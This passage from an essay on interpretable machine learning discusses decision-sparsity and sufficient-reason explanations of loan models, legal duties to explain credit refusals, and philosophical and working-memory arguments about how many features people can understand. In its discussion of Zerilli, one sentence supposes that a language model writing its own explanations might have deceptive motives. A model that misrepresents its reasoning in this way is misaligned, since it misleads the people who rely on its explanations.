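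A lower SEV+ does not necessarily make a model easier to understand. For a linear model, Sun and colleagues prove that the region of possible applicants for whom one feature is not enough has a volume proportional to

Πⱼ |g / βⱼ|

where g is how far the typical applicant's score lies from the threshold and βⱼ is the weight on feature j. In the loan model g is 6. If the bank changed only the constant so that typical applicants scored 7 instead of 11, g would be 2 and the volume would shrink 81-fold. More refusals would then have a one-feature explanation, but only because typical applicants would now barely pass and almost any problem would sink them.

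### Choosing the reference

Both values depend on the reference, the person treated as typical. When Sun and colleagues moved the reference closer to the boundary between the two decisions, the average SEV− of a linear model on the FICO data rose from 2.76 to 4.95. If the reference barely qualified, a refused applicant has to match them on nearly every feature to be approved.

An average person can also be a bad comparison. Sun and colleagues imagine a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who would be approved by the bank if they had 15. The explanation is short and true of the model, but it describes somebody who has had credit since the age of six. Their extension, *Improving Decision Sparsity*, offers several replacements for the single average. One sorts approved people into clusters and compares each applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster. An expert can inspect these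 centres in advance. Another moves the reference slightly, within a set limit, to where the model is more confident, which tends to shorten the explanation. In a decision tree, every end point with the other decision can serve as a reference, so the count becomes the smallest number of features that must change to reach any of those end points.

In an example from the FICO data, an applicant had an external risk score of 69, ten accounts in good standing and revolving balances at 117% of the credit limit. With the overall average as the reference, three features had to change, including the number of accounts in good standing, which had to rise from ten to 21.47. The nearest cluster also required three changes, but to different values, and the shifted reference required two. The tree method required only one change, a rise from 90% to 100% in the share of accounts that had never been late.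 That method works only for trees, so its explanation is for a different model. It is also not much use as advice, because the late payments have already happened.

A closer reference usually makes the explanation longer, although using clusters sometimes made the reference closer and the explanation shorter, as on the German loan data. Choosing a reference therefore requires judging which comparison would be useful to the applicant, and can't be done by explanation length alone.

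### Sufficient reasons

One can also ask which features guaranteed the decision. A sufficient reason for the decision about x is a set of features S such that

f(z) = f(x) for every z that has the same values as x on S

Anyone who matches the applicant on S gets the same decision, whatever their other features are.

Suppose a bank uses five yes-or-no features. It approves anyone who has no missed payments and either an income of at least $30,000 or a guarantor. It also approves anyone with an income of at least $30,000, debts below $20,000 and at least two years in their job. Mei, an applicant, meets all five conditions. Her income and lack of missed payments are a sufficient reason, because the bank would approve her with those two whatever the other three were. Her guarantor and lack of missed payments are another. Her income, debts and job tenure are a third, and would not be sufficient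 if any of the three were left out, even though shorter reasons exist.

A common way to find such reasons is to start with every feature and remove them one at a time, keeping each removal that preserves the guarantee. If the program removes Mei's missed payments first and then her guarantor, it gets stuck at the three-feature reason. Finding the shortest reason requires comparing different sets of features, and checking each set takes a lot of computation because the guarantee must hold for every combination of values of the features left out. With 40 yes-or-no features there are 780 possible pairs, and each pair leaves about 275 billion combinations of the other 38. Some methods avoid checking these combinations individually, but Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that for general neural networks the worst case still takes exponentially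 many checks, each of which is a hard problem.

Even the shortest reason may be long. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 20 of 40 conditions, and an applicant meets 19. Meeting one more would change the decision, so if typical applicants meet all 40, SEV− is 1. But a reason that guarantees the refusal must list all 21 unmet conditions, because if the list left one out, the applicant might meet 20. SEV+ is also 21. One feature can therefore be enough to explain how to change a decision even when no short list of features guarantees it.

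### Shorter reasons with weaker guarantees

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) shorten sufficient reasons by allowing some exceptions. In their invented example, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, covering such things as income, citizenship and the age of the account. They instead fix a maximum length k and look for the set S that solves

minimise P(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z matches x on S), with at most k features in S

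With k = 2, the reason might be an income of at least $65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. This reason is four conditions shorter, but perhaps 2% of the people who meet both conditions would get a different decision.

That 2% depends on the population of imaginary applicants. Koriche and colleagues make an imaginary applicant less likely the more features differ from the real applicant's, at a rate set by a number σ. At σ = 0, every combination of features is equally likely, including very strange ones. At σ = 2, each feature has about a 12% chance of differing from the real applicant's. A company that reports a low error should therefore say what population it used, because the same reason could be far less reliable among its actual customers.

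A list of conditions also can't show whether each one raised or lowered the model's output. Koriche and colleagues instead use short weighted sums that must equal the output for the person concerned. If a model sets a borrower's interest rate at 8%, the explanation might be that a low debt ratio subtracted 3 percentage points and a short credit history added 11. Finding the best such sum is intractable for neural networks, so they minimise an easier quantity, the average squared gap between the sum and the model's output on imagined cases. They prove that the error they want to minimise is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times this gap, where k is the number of features. For five features, the multiplier is 32 at σ = 0 and about 1.9 at σ = 2, so the guarantee is much more informative for people similar to the borrower. In their tests, these explanations had lower errors than those from LIME, a popular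 method that fits a simple linear model around one case. LIME's sums also did not exactly match the model's output.

Refaeli and colleagues keep the guarantee absolute but restrict the model or the range of changes. They work with neural additive models, which compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. Without interactions between features, the shortest explanation is fairly easy to find, because the possible losses from each feature can be added. In the four-feature loan model, the typical applicant's score of 11 is 6 points above the threshold, so an explanation can omit any features that together could lower the score by at most 6 points. If each feature can worsen by one unit, $10,000 less income would lower the score by 2 points, $10,000 more debt by 3, one year less in the job by 1, and one missed payment by 4. Income, debt and job tenure could together lower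 it by exactly 6, so the explanation can name only the clean payment record. If each feature can worsen by two units, the explanation must also include debt. If the features can take any value, it can omit only job tenure and must name the other three.

Interactions make the problem hard again because one feature can affect several terms at once. Refaeli and colleagues prove that this happens even when each term involves only a small, fixed number of features. Their first remedy is a stricter requirement called strong sufficiency, which lets an omitted feature take different values in different terms. Suppose a feature appears in two terms, and its value determines which one equals 3 and which equals −2. The total is always 1, so an explanation could safely leave the feature out. Strong sufficiency also allows for the impossible case in which both terms equal −2, so the explanation might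 include the feature anyway. The explanation is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may not be the shortest.

Their second remedy limits which features can interact, so that the features fall into small separate groups. The program can then find the shortest ordinary sufficient reason. On nine datasets, these reasons used between 1.6% and 31.3% of the features on average. The highest figure was for German loans, where reasons found by simply removing features in order used 66.3%. The guarantees covered only small changes, within a radius of 0.1 around each person's data, but anyone who reads "these features guaranteed the decision" would probably assume they covered much more.

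### Legal duties to give reasons

Lawmakers have mostly required short explanations without limiting the size of the model. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

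The commentary also lets a lender choose the factors by contrast, picking those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. If we treat the typical applicant in the loan example as the average, Daniel's letter would list missed payments, then income, then debt. The lender does not have to say how each factor counted against him, so the letter could be shorter and less useful than a counterfactual explanation. The limit of about four factors is based on a regulator's judgement, not an experiment.

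Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

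Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to people significantly harmed by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many that score creditworthiness, if EU law does not already give them this right. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the *National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

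### What a short explanation can leave out

The main objection is that whoever chooses the reasons can leave out the important ones. Suppose the bank adds a fifth feature that takes five points off anyone in certain postcodes. An applicant who is typical except for one missed payment and such a postcode scores 11 − 4 − 5 = 2, and the bank refuses. Clearing the missed payment would bring the score to 6, and changing the postcode would bring it to 7. Both are correct one-feature explanations, and a bank that wants to avoid discussing postcodes can send the first. The American commentary addresses this problem by forbidding lenders to leave out a principal reason, but applicants can't easily check whether a lender has complied.

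Giving more than one explanation helps reveal a model's faults. Bender and colleagues describe a classifier that stops calling a person blond if the hair gets darker or the person gains a beard. Someone who saw only the first change would think the classifier worked properly. SEV+ would also have exposed the problem in the postcode case, since neither the missed payment nor the postcode is enough on its own to get a typical applicant rejected, so the explanation has to name both.

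Choosing explanations that sound sensible can also hide a model's faults. Sun and colleagues compared SEV with DiCE, a method that searches for varied counterfactuals, on boosted trees that predict reoffending. For one man, DiCE found that the prediction would change to "won't reoffend" if he had committed five juvenile crimes instead of one. Sun and colleagues reasonably call this explanation nonsensical and prefer SEV's, which changed his prior offences from two to one. But the model did respond that way to more juvenile crimes, and an auditor would want to know. They acknowledge that explanations can also obscure a model's biases when designers leave out features that people can't change. With sex and age excluded, about 34% of a linear model's high-risk predictions on the reoffending data had no explanation. Retraining reduced this to about 3%, with accuracy falling from 68% to 65%.

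Some short explanations are also wrong about the model. LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, query the model repeatedly with random parts of the input replaced, record how the output changes and estimate which features mattered. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats each query as a noisy message that carries a limited amount of information. If three of 40 features matter, there are 9,880 possible sets of three, and identifying the right one takes about 13.3 bits. When the queries supply less than that, no method can reliably find the right set, even if a short and true explanation exists. Karakaya and Ercetin also found cases where the queries carried enough information but the standard fitting procedures still failed. They cite Rao's result that any explanatory model much simpler than the original must make appreciable errors, which supports Rudin's complaint about adding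 a second model to explain the first.

This last criticism does not apply to SEV and sufficient reasons, because they do not approximate the model. The bank can run the model on the altered form to confirm that Daniel would have got the loan with no missed payments and a typical income. That claim is exact however many features the model has. It might still mislead him about the world, since a person whose income rises often changes in other ways too. Sun and colleagues list such causal links among the limits of their method.

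This reply seems to me to count against the 2023 claim if understanding a decision means knowing what would have changed it. In that sense, a person can understand a decision by a model that uses hundreds of features. Norrenbrock and colleagues could answer that Daniel understands one fact about the decision but not the decision itself. He could not predict what the bank would do with his neighbour's application, or notice that the model had put the wrong sign on a feature missing from his letter. To do either, somebody has to look at the features that the short explanation leaves out.

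## The case that people can understand decisions with many features

Looking at every feature is not always hard. Suppose a charity has a list of 101 named conditions for its grants, such as "the applicant publishes accounts" and "the project has a local partner". The selection committee approves any application that meets at least 51. Amina's application meets 52, so the committee approves it. A learned model could have the same form, with a weight of 1 on each condition.

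No short list of conditions guarantees Amina's approval. Any sufficient reason for it must include at least 51 of the 52 conditions she meets, much as the refusal by the bank with 40 conditions required a list of 21. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) also requires that a reason contain nothing superfluous. Under that definition, Amina's approval has 52 different reasons, each leaving out one condition she meets.

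Yet almost anybody can understand the rule, and it passes all four tests of understanding. A person can predict any decision by counting ticks. They can work out that the committee would have refused Amina if she had met two fewer conditions, whichever two they were. They would notice a condition that rewarded applicants for having misspent an earlier grant. They can argue about whether publishing accounts should count for more than having a local partner.

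*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) reports a common criticism that explanations of this type may become too long to comprehend when there are many variables. The paper shows that ruling out impossible combinations of values can shorten some explanations. That would not help if applications can meet the charity's conditions in any combination. But nobody needs to read a list of 51 conditions to understand Amina's approval, because the rule behind it is easy to understand.

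### Whether the count is a single feature

A defender of the 2023 claim can reply that Amina's approval rests on one feature, the number of conditions met. That feature is interpretable because anyone can state what the number means and recognise it in a new application.

A defender can give this reply about any decision that people understand, by naming whatever they have grasped and counting it as one feature. The claim then can't be false, but it doesn't help a designer either, since a model with 10,000 inputs might satisfy it. To make the claim testable, we have to define a feature before asking whether people understand the decision. Norrenbrock and colleagues do this for their classifier, where each feature is a column in the final table of weights. By that definition, the committee's rule has 101 features with non-zero weights. People can understand its decisions, so the claim is false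 as Norrenbrock and colleagues state it.

The defender might instead define features as the units a reader holds in mind, which psychologists call chunks. This claim is more interesting, but testing it requires a way to count a reader's chunks without first finding out whether the reader understood the decision.

The counterexample is also unusually easy to understand because all the conditions count the same. A reader can forget which ones Amina met and remember only the total. If the conditions had different weights, the reader would need to know each weight.

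### Additive models

Additive models are a more realistic case, because their features can differ in importance. The output is a sum of separate contributions:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each function fⱼ depends on one feature and can have almost any shape. Ruth's loan model is the special case in which every function is a straight line. In any additive model, changing one feature while holding the others fixed changes the output by an amount that does not depend on their values. A reader can therefore plot each function as a curve and study it alone. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes this as a two-stage process in which people use the form of the sum to separate the features and then examine the curves.

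The pneumonia model that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death was nearly additive. Rich Caruana and colleagues built it with 46 features and 56 components, so most of the components were curves for single features. The curve for age is low and flat for young patients, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Neither the jump nor the drop looks biological, and one guess is that doctors treated patients less aggressively in their late eighties and more aggressively after 100. Someone can notice both changes without looking at the curve for any other feature.

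The asthma component was just as easy to isolate, and the model's designers could set it to zero without changing the rest of the model. The model adds up contributions to the log odds of death, so each contribution multiplies the odds by some factor. With a hypothetical asthma component of −0.3, a history of asthma would multiply any patient's odds of dying by about 0.74. The designers could also add a feature for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and retrain the model, which would then probably associate the lower risk with the care rather than the disease. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because other features that tend to accompany asthma could reproduce the same pattern.

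This case is evidence that a person can follow a decision without weighing all the features together. A doctor can see that the model lowered an asthmatic patient's predicted risk because of the asthma, and that it should not have done so. The case is weaker evidence that the doctor understands the decision as a whole. To explain why the patient's total risk was low, the doctor must also compare the asthma's contribution with the others. Sorting the contributions by size makes this easy if three of them dominate, but not if forty matter about equally.

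More curves also take longer to read. At a minute each, 46 curves take about 45 minutes and 4,000 take about 67 hours. An auditor might spend that long on a model that thousands of hospitals use, but a patient would not.

### What interactions take away

The remaining components of the pneumonia model describe interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. One of them, which combines age and cancer, gives younger cancer patients a higher risk than older ones, perhaps because people who develop cancer early tend to be seriously ill. The age curve alone would therefore mislead a doctor about a 40-year-old with cancer. The doctor needs a chart that shows both features together.

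The number of such charts can grow quickly. Forty-six features form 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible triples, and an interaction among three features doesn't fit on an ordinary two-dimensional chart. Caruana and colleagues kept their model readable partly by including only a few pairs.

However, a rule can involve many interactions and still be easy to understand. Suppose the charity approved an application whenever the number of conditions it met was odd. Changing any one condition would reverse the decision, and whether the change helped or harmed the applicant would depend on the other 100. If every combination of conditions were equally likely, each condition would have no effect on average, so the 101 separate curves would all be flat. Yet anyone could state and apply the rule.

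A rule can also be hard to follow even if it has few features. Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways. A model that assigned a random answer to each combination would stay within George Miller's limit, but a person could use it only by looking up each case in a table. This suggests that rules are often hard because of the number of exceptions a person has to learn, though it does not refute the 2023 claim. The random table has up to 128 exceptions, while the odd-number rule requires a person to learn only one operation and repeat it 101 times.

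### Kinds of part and the operating system

A short online post, *Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components*, makes a related argument about neural networks. Many methods for analysing a network look for a description in which few parts are active for any one input, so that a researcher can briefly explain how the network handles that input. The post argues that there is no reason to assume networks work this way, and that people can understand systems that use many parts at once. Its example is an operating system, which may use thousands of parts for a single task. According to the post, people still understand operating systems well because the total number of parts is small enough to learn.

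Using fewer features in each decision can also mean that people have more features to learn. Twenty parts that can each be on or off combine in more than a million ways. If a researcher gave every combination its own feature, each decision would use only one feature, but people would have to learn more than a million of them.

The operating system is a less convincing example than it first appears. If one task uses thousands of parts, the whole system has at least that many, more than anyone can keep in mind. People seem to manage because the parts come in relatively few kinds and because engineers have arranged them in layers. A programmer who saves a document thinks about a file and ignores the operations underneath. Engineers also divide the work, so a memory specialist may know little about the networking code. Together they understand the system, but the 2023 claim is about what one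 person can understand. Programmers also name and document the parts of an operating system so that other programmers can read it, while nobody names the parts of a neural network as it trains.

The example therefore supports the narrower claim that people can follow a process with thousands of steps if the steps are of familiar kinds and someone has organised them well. For the 2023 classifier, this supports the limit of 50 features in total, because a person who has learned all 50 can recognise the features used in any decision. It does not support the limit of about five features per class.

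A reply to the post disputes its premise about networks. If a layer performs more computations than it has neurons, the known ways of fitting them in work only when each input uses few of those computations. This is a reason to expect few active features in some networks, but it does not show that people would fail to understand a network with more active features.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

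Several philosophers have asked what it means to understand a machine learning model, but they do not all mean the same thing by "understanding". Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing understanding in terms of a person's abilities, which makes the differences easier to see.

Räz writes about the function that a model computes across all possible inputs, not about a single decision. People grasp this function to the extent that they can work out how changing an input would change the output, or predict roughly how the function behaves without calculating. How they do this depends on the model. In a linear model, such as Ruth's loan table, a given change in a feature has the same effect whatever the input. In a decision tree, people can't infer the outcome at one end point from the outcome at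 the next, so they have to start with the whole tree and work down.

A model of a simple type can still be hard to understand. A decision tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so it can match a function that nobody could grasp. Räz identifies four things that make a function harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more irregular curves and more complicated interactions. Designers often have to accept more of one to get less of another. For example, additive models allow almost any curve but no interactions, while multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) allow interactions but build everything from straight-line pieces. MARS penalises both extra features and extra breaks between the pieces, and Räz finds no theoretical reason for choosing any particular balance between the two.

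On this account, adding features reduces understanding gradually. Räz thinks it implausible that a linear model becomes wholly uninterpretable just because it has too many features to draw. He allows that people may lose their grasp of a model at some point, but doesn't say where. Stating necessary and sufficient conditions would require combining all four kinds of difficulty into a single scale and then justifying a cut-off on it, which he expects to be very hard.

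Räz's account conflicts with the 2023 claim, which depends on such a cut-off, at least for the number of features. He agrees with the claim's supporters that smaller models are easier to understand. He is writing about whole functions, so he does not directly refute a claim about single decisions, but someone who understood the whole function could presumably explain many of its decisions.

### Understanding the world through an opaque model

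Other philosophers care less about the model than about what people can learn from it. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, by Emily Sullivan, begins with a model that doesn't use machine learning. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, but only evidence from real cities, not more detail about how the coins moved, could show whether they had done so there.

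Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it leaves the link between the model and the world in doubt. She argues that link uncertainty is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a deep network, provided scientists know broadly how the network works. She supports this by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque.

The first network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical problems. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its designers suggested this might be because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is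 a poor predictor of who will develop the disease. This implies that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is less clear than with the mole network what the predictions reveal.

The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out which of two people was gay with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory about exposure to hormones before birth. But many of the features the network used reflected grooming and how people present themselves on dating sites, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of why people differ in sexual orientation.

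These cases show that outside evidence matters, but they don't show that the workings of the network are irrelevant. In the third case, critics needed to know something about the features the network used to see how weak the link was. Sullivan has since written that what matters is which higher-level features a model relies on and how well outside evidence supports them. This view keeps a version of the requirement that features be interpretable but drops the requirement that they be few. Philosophers still debate how far her comparison between deep networks and simple models like Schelling's holds, most recently in Jensen (2026), *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*.

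Sullivan's argument addresses a different question more than it contradicts the 2023 claim. She is concerned with understanding moles, diseases or cities, and she accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works. A patient could learn from the network why doctors worry about a mole without being able to explain how the network classified it.

### Explanations as idealised models

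Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods such as LIME, which use a simpler model to explain the original model's decisions. Rudin and others object that the simpler model works differently from the original and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher accepts both points but argues that people can still gain significant understanding.

He compares LIME to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to its amount. The law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact. Physicists have a more accurate equation that accounts for the interactions, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation. On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that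 contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. This is a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand.

LIME's falsehoods can help in a similar way. When it explains the classification of a photograph, it greys out the regions it finds unimportant, as if they had no influence. Some had a little, but greying them out lets the reader focus on the regions that mattered more. In a well-known example, LIME revealed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Engineers could act on this even though the network did not compute a linear formula.

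The comparison is weakest when readers cannot tell an idealisation from an error. Physicists know roughly when the gas law holds, and any competent user of it knows that molecules interact. An applicant who reads that job tenure contributed nothing to a refusal cannot know whether that is nearly true, true only for similar applicants, or a mistake in the fit. Fleisher grants that mistakes can also make a model simpler, and says that an idealised model must also succeed in the usual ways, such as by making useful predictions. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) is also about how to decide which distortions are legitimate and which are deceptive.

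Fleisher is concerned with understanding why a model reached a particular decision, which is also what the 2023 claim is about. If he is right, the claim is false, because people can understand decisions by networks that use a vast number of features. But he doesn't think people can take in all those features. An explanation has to be simple enough for its reader, so his argument supports giving people short explanations of large models more than showing them everything.

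### Explaining by aims and reasons

A person can also explain a decision without listing features. Someone who wants to know whether a council's ban on tall buildings was justified asks for the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a wish to protect nearby parks, not for scans of the councillors' brains. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that when a machine takes over a human decision, people should usually accept the same kind of explanation. Such an explanation describes the machine as if it had beliefs and aims, such as the belief that snow in a picture indicates a wolf, though Zerilli does not suppose that the machine literally has beliefs. The explanation is good enough if it is brief and lets people predict other decisions reasonably well.

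Zerilli mostly uses "understanding" to mean being able to judge whether a decision was justified. In that sense he contradicts the 2023 claim, because the explanation can be adequate however many features the machine uses. But his standard is hard to apply. Predictions based on the explanation should be at least as accurate as predictions based on the reasons people give for their own decisions, and he concedes that the accuracy of the latter may be impossible to measure. He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a model that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but less safe for a language model that writes its own explanations.

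Zerilli recognises that a reason is sometimes not enough. A doctor who learns that the pneumonia model counts asthma in a patient's favour can't tell whether it should without knowing where the pattern came from. He also sees a problem when many features contribute equally to a decision. If the explanation omits some of them, people may not be able to predict what the system will do, but if it includes them all, it may be too long to be useful.

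Amina's approval is easy to explain at the level of aims, although it looks like a case of this kind. The committee wants applications that meet most of its conditions, and anyone who knows this can predict its decisions. This explanation is short because the conditions are interchangeable. A lender's model with forty features of different weights may have no such summary, and then a person can only go through the features one by one. Zerilli calls a model like this intelligible, because people can inspect it, but not fathomable, because they can't contemplate it all at once. He attributes the difficulty to practical limits on human attention and working memory, the same limits that Norrenbrock and colleagues treat as decisive.

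## What the limits of working memory imply

Zerilli, like Norrenbrock and colleagues, appeals to working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep ready for use. Designers who want a number for it usually cite *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) infer from Miller's paper that explanations should be limited in size, but add that finding the right limit takes experiments. Miller did not study explanations or decisions, and mainly reviewed experiments in which people identified simple stimuli, such as tones, or repeated lists.

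### What Miller measured

In one experiment, listeners heard tones of different pitches and identified each by a number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more.

Miller expressed such results in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and n bits are enough to choose among 2ⁿ. With up to 14 tones, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six pitches apart. Miller collected similar figures for other stimuli, including some that varied in several ways at once.

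| What people judged | Features that varied | Bits conveyed | Stimuli they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 1 | 3.25 | 10 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 2 | 4.6 | 24 |
| Tones with five values per feature | 6 | 7.2 | 150 |
| Tones with two values per feature | 8 | 6.9 | 120 |

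For stimuli that varied in only one way, people could distinguish about 6.5 categories on average. This measures how finely people can judge a single feature, not how many features they can consider. It might be a reason for a bank to sort incomes into seven bands, but not to use only seven features.

People could tell far more stimuli apart when more features varied, although they judged each feature less accurately. With six features, their judgments carried 7.2 bits in total, or only 1.2 bits per feature, little more than is needed to tell high from low. Miller suspected that people can't judge more than about ten features at once, but he said there was no objective evidence for this. His paper gives no firmer limit on the number of features.

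Miller also found the number seven in memory for lists, since adults can usually repeat about seven random digits. People remembered about five words chosen from a set of 1,000, even though each word carries about three times as much information as a digit. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can remember seven digits, or about 23 bits, would remember only two or three of these words. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly constant number of familiar units, which he called chunks, however much information each one contains.

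Miller thought that identifying tones and remembering lists involved different limits, and suspected that the similarity between those limits was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". In *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2015) quotes an email in which Miller recalled knowing even in 1954 that one measure of memory gave a limit of only about four. Miller wrote that he was "stuck with 7 because of the absolute judgment results", meaning the results of the experiments with tones and similar stimuli.

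### Chunks and Cowan's four

The letters *fbicbsibmirs* are hard to remember as a list of twelve, but someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS has only four things to remember. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) gives this example and defines a chunk as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The number of chunks therefore depends on what the reader already knows, and a person who has never heard of these American organisations may still have twelve letters to remember.

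Practice can make chunks larger. Miller describes a researcher, Sidney Smith, who taught himself to rename groups of binary digits. In groups of three, for example, 101 000 100 111 001 110 becomes 504716. After long practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who studied the scheme for five or ten minutes improved much less than expected, and Miller thought this was because the translation has to become almost automatic. A loan officer who has read thousands of applications may therefore see a few familiar patterns where an applicant reading one refusal letter sees a dozen separate facts.

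Cowan argues that people can hold only three to five chunks, about four on average, when they can't group or rehearse the items. Experimenters can prevent grouping and rehearsal by showing a large display very briefly, or by making people repeat a single word while they look. On this view, people who remember seven items have usually combined some of them or drawn on another kind of memory.

Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has one limit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people remembered about eight digits, six words, four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. Some psychologists think that people have a fixed amount of attention, which they can spread thinly over many items.

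Norrenbrock and colleagues use an average of five features per class, which is meant to suit everyone. If memory did limit the number of features people can follow to four, five would be too many for many people, since it is at the top of Cowan's range.

A defender who applies the limit to chunks instead needs an independent way to count them, and Cowan describes one. People tend to recite the items within a chunk quickly and pause before the next chunk. A researcher could ask a loan officer to recall an application with forty features, count the groups, and test separately whether the officer understood the decision. This would be difficult, as Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, describes measurement as a continuing problem in research on chunking.

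### Why a memory limit is not a limit on features

Even if people can hold only four chunks in mind, they may understand decisions with more than four features, because they usually have the explanation on the page. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can report what is in their memory and then refill it from the display. Somebody studying Ruth's loan table can refill their memory in the same way.

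A reader can also take the features one at a time, as the clerk did when adding up Ruth's score. *Planning Following Stroke* calls this segmentation, which means dividing a task into manageable parts and doing them one after another. Segmentation works well for additive models.

Combining several features into one concept can also reduce the load. The same paper gives the example of speed, which relates distance to time but which a driver can read as a single number. A bank can likewise combine debt and income into a debt-to-income ratio. If the bank's limit is 25%, an applicant with $12,000 of debt and an income of $40,000 exceeds the limit with a ratio of 30%. The applicant has one number to think about instead of two, and unlike z₁ in the blended loan model, it has a familiar meaning.

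But combining the features hides how they are related. Someone who knows only that the ratio is 30% can't tell whether earning $5,000 more would be enough. It would not, because the ratio would still be almost 27%, but paying off $2,000 of debt would lower it to exactly 25%. The applicant needs the original two features to work this out.

Even so, a reader faced with forty features may lose patience or forget an early row that matters later. Those problems depend on the reader's time, the layout of the page and the question the reader wants to answer, so neither Miller's nor Cowan's number determines how many features are too many.

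### Features that people must consider together

Memory limits matter more when features interact. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cakes two points higher than frozen ones, and fresh carrot cakes five points higher than frozen ones. The interaction between freshness and flavour is the difference between these two differences:

5 − 2 = 3

If those were plain cakes, and the same calculation for iced cakes gives 1, there is also a three-way interaction among freshness, flavour and icing:

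3 − 1 = 2

A four-way interaction would compare this last number between, say, adults and children. At each step, the reader needs all the earlier comparisons to understand the new one, so they have no obvious way to consider the variables separately.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) used problems like this in *How many variables can humans process?* to test how many variables people can consider together. Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented results on an everyday topic, with an incomplete description of the interaction, and participants had to choose the wording that matched the chart. Every variable had two values. The researchers tried to keep the amount of reading constant when they compared levels of difficulty. For example, they compared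 one three-way interaction, which needs eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions, which need four bars each.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), they also became less confident as the problems became more complex, and made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can handle at most about four variables in a single structure.

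This is better evidence for the 2023 claim than Miller's paper, because the participants had to interpret information, not just remember it, and they struggled even with the charts in front of them. The study was small, though. A five-way interaction also needs 32 bars, twice as many as a four-way one, so some of the failure with five-way interactions may have come from the size of the chart.

The limit also depends on how people have to represent the interaction. The charity's odd-number rule is easy to state even though it is an interaction among 101 conditions. A chart of the same rule with only five conditions would have 32 bars, and a reader who did not notice the pattern might be as confused as Halford's participants.

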